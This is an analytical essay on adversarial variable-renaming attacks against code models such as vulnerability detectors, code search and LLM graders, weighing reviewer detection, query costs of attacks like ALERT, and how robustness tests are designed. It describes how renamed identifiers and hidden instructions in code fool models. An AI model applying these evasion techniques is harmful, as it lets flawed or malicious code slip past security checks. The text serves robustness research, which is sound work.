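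Renaming makes more sense when the attacker can change little else, for example when adding a flaw to an existing function that has to keep its structure. But the reviewer then usually sees the old name beside the new one, which makes an odd name easier to spot.

### Code that nobody reads first

Software projects commonly require a person to approve a change before it is merged. If a vulnerability detector is part of that process, someone will probably see the names in the code. But people also use code models to avoid reading code, and then no one may ever see an odd name.

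Automated grading is one example. In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders on student programs altered without changing their behaviour. Renaming was one of several kinds of alteration, but the highest failure rates came from instructions hidden elsewhere in the code. In a large course, a teacher might open a submission only if the student appealed. Odd names could still count against the student if the grading scheme rewarded readable code, or if a teacher checked a sample of programs later. These possibilities give the student some reason to choose plausible names, but a person may still not see the code before the grade takes effect.

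In malware triage, a model chooses which suspicious programs experts will read, which reverses the order in code review. A program that fools the model may therefore never reach an expert. Odd names are unlikely to stand out to experts who do read malware, since malware writers already encrypt payloads and vary their programs automatically.

Renaming local variables is often useless against a malware detector. Compilation normally discards those names, so they can't affect a detector that examines the compiled program. The attack is more relevant to malware distributed as source code, such as scripts. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android malware classifiers by transplanting code automatically instead of relying on renaming. This took a few minutes per app on average, and they still required the result to look inconspicuous.

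Code search provides the best evidence that renaming can matter when nobody inspects the code first. A search system compares a developer's question with a large collection of programs and returns the closest matches, usually using program embeddings computed in advance to save time. The renamed code runs normally, and no one has to approve its names at this stage.

Wang and colleagues found that renaming identifiers can move irrelevant code up the search results. They prepared the changes using a small model they could run themselves, and the changes also worked on larger models, including commercial ones whose inner workings they couldn't see. They measured the damage by mean reciprocal rank, which scores a search 1 if the right result comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages over all searches. On one benchmark this score fell by as much as 0.77. The attack targets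 particular queries, so an attacker would have to guess what developers will search for.

A developer eventually sees the results, but the attack may have done some of its harm by then. Irrelevant code ranked at the top pushes better answers down, even if everyone who reads it rejects it. Getting a developer to copy malicious code is harder, because the developer has to read it without noticing the problem, and its names are only one of the things that could reveal it.

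Wang and colleagues still restrict names because their method otherwise tends to produce long, unintelligible ones that programmers and coding agents could easily detect. They require each new name to keep the old one's style, such as its underscores or capital letters, and report that this makes the attack only slightly less effective. The rule doesn't restrict meaning, so a name that follows it can still be nonsense in its context.

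A developer may carefully review what a coding assistant writes without ever seeing the code it read from outside repositories, including any files with altered names. Wang and colleagues argue that assistants that use embeddings to find relevant code inherit the weaknesses of code search. That seems likely, but an assistant can ignore an irrelevant result, so a change in search rankings doesn't show that it will write worse code. The NameTrap attack targets such assistants more directly.

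Sometimes a person reads the code and doesn't care about the names. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who need to get a stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the audience notices the change but still wants to watch. Someone who publishes a program anonymously and renames its variables to defeat an authorship model may be in a similar position, since the users mainly want the program to work.

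### Where the 21.7% comes from

The claim that odd names lead to rejection rests on a figure from Yang and colleagues, who say that reviewers rejected 21.7% of Eclipse and Mozilla patches over names or conventions. They cite Tao, Han and Kim (2014), *Writing Acceptable Patches*, but that study measured something else.

Tao and colleagues examined 300 patches, 162 from Eclipse and 138 from Mozilla, all of which reviewers had already rejected. They read the review comments and recorded the reasons for rejection. One patch could have several, and an Eclipse patch reproduced in the paper has six. The percentages they give are shares of all the reasons recorded:

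| Reason | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Suboptimal solution | 24.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 22.3% |
| Violating coding style | 9.7% |
| Bad naming | 6.3% |
| Missing documentation | 5.7% |
| Seven other reasons | 31.4% |

Naming and style together account for 16.0% of the reasons, and names alone account for 6.3%. Adding missing documentation to these two gives exactly 21.7%, which is probably how the figure arose, although neither paper explains it that way. None of these numbers is a share of all submitted patches.

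The share of rejected patches with a naming complaint could be higher than 6.3%. If reviewers gave an average of two reasons per patch, and naming was counted at most once per patch, the share would be 12.6%. But an attacker would want to know how often a patch with a bad name is rejected, and a sample of rejected patches can't show that.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 patches and reviewers reject 400, of which 25 have a naming complaint. If 30 patches had bad names, reviewers rejected more than 80% of those. If 250 had bad names, reviewers rejected 10% of them and accepted the rest. Both cases would look the same to someone who examined only the rejected patches.

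A patch that drew a naming complaint may have failed for another reason. Tao and colleagues asked 246 developers to rate how decisive each of the 12 reasons was, and bad naming was among the less decisive, far below compilation errors, failed tests and new bugs. Developers did find bad names relatively easy to judge, which gives the premise some support because reviewers can raise such complaints with little effort.

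In these projects, a rejection often meant the author should revise the patch and resubmit it. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly 40% of patches to the Firefox browser were resubmitted at least once. A reviewer who asks for a clearer name can therefore stop an attack without suspecting one, because the revision changes the detector's input. The premise is most convincing in this mild form, which requires reviewers to object to the name but not to recognise an attack. There is little evidence on how often an unwarned reviewer would object.

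Bad naming, the category cited in favour of natural-looking names, also includes names that look natural but are inaccurate. In the example Tao and colleagues print, a reviewer objected to a method called `getActiveEditor` because it worked with whatever editor it received, active or not, although the name is conventional and easy to read. Reviewers who check names this closely would also reject some of the plausible but false names that attacks can produce.

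The developers also rated inconsistent or misleading documentation as significantly more decisive than missing documentation. The survey didn't cover this comparison for names, but if the developers feel the same about them, a reviewer who noticed that `smallest` was a misleading name in the `scan` function would object to it more strongly than to `x7`.

### When an odd name is worth the risk

Suppose that a person does read the code and sometimes rejects odd names. It still doesn't follow that an attacker should avoid them. If fooling the model and getting past the reader are independent, then:

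chance of success = chance that the model errs × chance that the reader accepts the code

Suppose an attacker's odd variable names fool the model 60% of the time and plausible ones fool it 30% of the time. If readers accept 90% of the programs with plausible names, attacks using those names succeed 27% of the time overall. Attacks using odd names succeed more often than that only if readers accept more than 45% of the programs containing them. Their success rate is 30% if readers accept half of those programs and 12% if they accept 20%.

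The calculation leaves out what happens to an attacker who fails. Tao and colleagues found that a contributor's reputation affects how reviewers treat a patch, so someone who has spent a year earning a project's trust may not want to risk it on an implausible name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Someone with many disposable accounts has less to lose, so plausible names matter less to them, even when the same reviewer reads the code.

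### What the attack costs

ALERT averaged about 1,900 queries per program, and about 2,700 against CodeBERT on the Java vulnerability test suite. That many queries could be expensive against a commercial service, and Yang et al. and Du et al. both point out that they could also look suspicious.

Most of those queries were spent on programs that ALERT failed to attack. Dividing the average number of queries by the success rate gives the expected number per adversarial example, if the averages include failed attempts, as they appear to. These are the results for CodeBERT on the same test suite:

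| Attack | Queries per program | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 236 | 31.10% | About 760 |
| WIR-Random | 276 | 18.17% | About 1,500 |
| MHM | 1,877 | 57.12% | About 3,300 |
| ALERT | 2,719 | 4.23% | About 64,000 |

ALERT needs enough queries to deter anyone who has to pay for them. But ACCENT also restricts its names, by similarity to the originals, and it needed the fewest queries of the four attacks, so an attack can constrain names without needing many queries. The comparison covers only one model and one test suite, and passing ACCENT's similarity check is weak evidence that a reader would accept the names.

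Lack of access to the model's confidence may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than a limit on queries. Suppose one replacement name lowers the model's confidence in the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55 and another has no effect. If the service returns only "vulnerable" or "safe", the attacker sees the same output for both names, and a search like ALERT's loses its main source of guidance.

Someone who can download the victim model avoids both problems. The queries are then almost free, and in Du and colleagues' tests ALERT took about two minutes per program on this task. An attacker without access to the victim could prepare names on a similar model and hope that they transfer, as Wang and colleagues' did in code search. Names may not transfer as well in vulnerability detection, where they have to change whether one particular model labels a program "safe" or "vulnerable".

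The attacker may also have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of stop signs. Researchers have altered signs so that a self-driving car's vision system misreads them, but an attacker could simply put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker can reach the same goal without causing a model to make a mistake, experiments on such mistakes may miss something important about the system's security.

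An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account may be able to approve harmful code without fooling either the detector or a reviewer. Another might find a flaw that the detector misses whatever names the code uses. Renaming is still an attractive addition to these methods, whether or not it would be enough by itself, because it is easy to automate and doesn't change what the code does.

### What the test is for

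The argument from code review concerns attackers, but researchers also rename variables to estimate how reliable a model is on ordinary code, or to test whether its answers depend on names. Each purpose calls for different names.

An experimenter modeling an attacker should allow any name the attacker could use without being caught. A patch to a closely reviewed project needs names that a reviewer wouldn't question, but a homework assignment that no person will read could use any legal name. In the homework case, allowing only plausible names would make the model under attack appear safer than it is.

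It also matters whether the attacker moves before or after the defender. Yang and colleagues trained their victim models further on adversarial examples. The retrained CodeBERT models gave the right answer on 87.59% of the examples that ALERT had used to fool the old ones. But ALERT had chosen the names in those examples to fool the old models, and Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. A real attacker could run ALERT again on the retrained model, and accuracy on the old examples doesn't measure how often that would work.

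Estimating reliability on ordinary code is a different problem, because the names should then be as common in the test as they are in practice:

expected error rate = Σ P(v) × error(v)

A model's overall error rate is the sum of P(v) × error(v) over every kind of name v, where P(v) is how often programmers use that kind of name and error(v) is how often the model errs when they do. Suppose 99.9% of programs have ordinary names, on which a model errs 5% of the time, and 0.1% have bizarre names, on which it errs 80% of the time. Its overall error rate is then 5.08%. A test that used only bizarre names would measure an error rate of 80%, which is correct for those names but gives almost no information about the model's everyday performance.

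Le-Cong and colleagues make this case for program repair. They argue that testing tools on unnatural rewrites encourages developers to fix weaknesses that matter little in practice, when they should first fix those triggered by natural variation. They also found that the tools' relative robustness changed considerably when the test included unnatural rewrites, so someone choosing a repair tool using such a test could pick the wrong one.

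Even a test restricted to natural names can overstate how often a model fails on ordinary code if an attack chooses the names. Suppose a variable has 30 equally plausible replacements and only one of them changes the model's answer. ALERT would try them all, find that one and record a success. A developer who picked one of the 30 at random would trigger the error about 3% of the time. Measuring reliability on ordinary code therefore requires sampling names roughly as programmers choose them, without regard to their effect on the model. Spiess and colleagues drew common names at random from real projects, which avoids favoring names that cause errors, but many of those names won't suit the program.

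Unnatural names are much more useful for exposing a model's dependence on names. Two programs that differ only in their names but get different answers are enough to prove the dependence, even if no one would ever write the second program. Renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` changed the victim model's answer, which proved the dependence as firmly as renaming it to `queue` did. In vulnerability detection, renaming a local variable leaves any flaw in place, so a changed answer also means that the model is wrong about one of the two programs.

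An experimenter can't tell from a single odd name why the model's answer changed. The model may have relied on the meaning of `buffer`, or the new name may have disrupted the model by being long or unfamiliar. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could try three replacements in turn, each with the same number of tokens: a placeholder, a common word from an unrelated program and a false description. If only the false description changed the answer, its meaning would be the likely cause. If all three did, the loss of the original name would be a better explanation. A rule that allowed only natural names would exclude the placeholder, and perhaps the unrelated word, so the experimenter could no longer tell these explanations apart.
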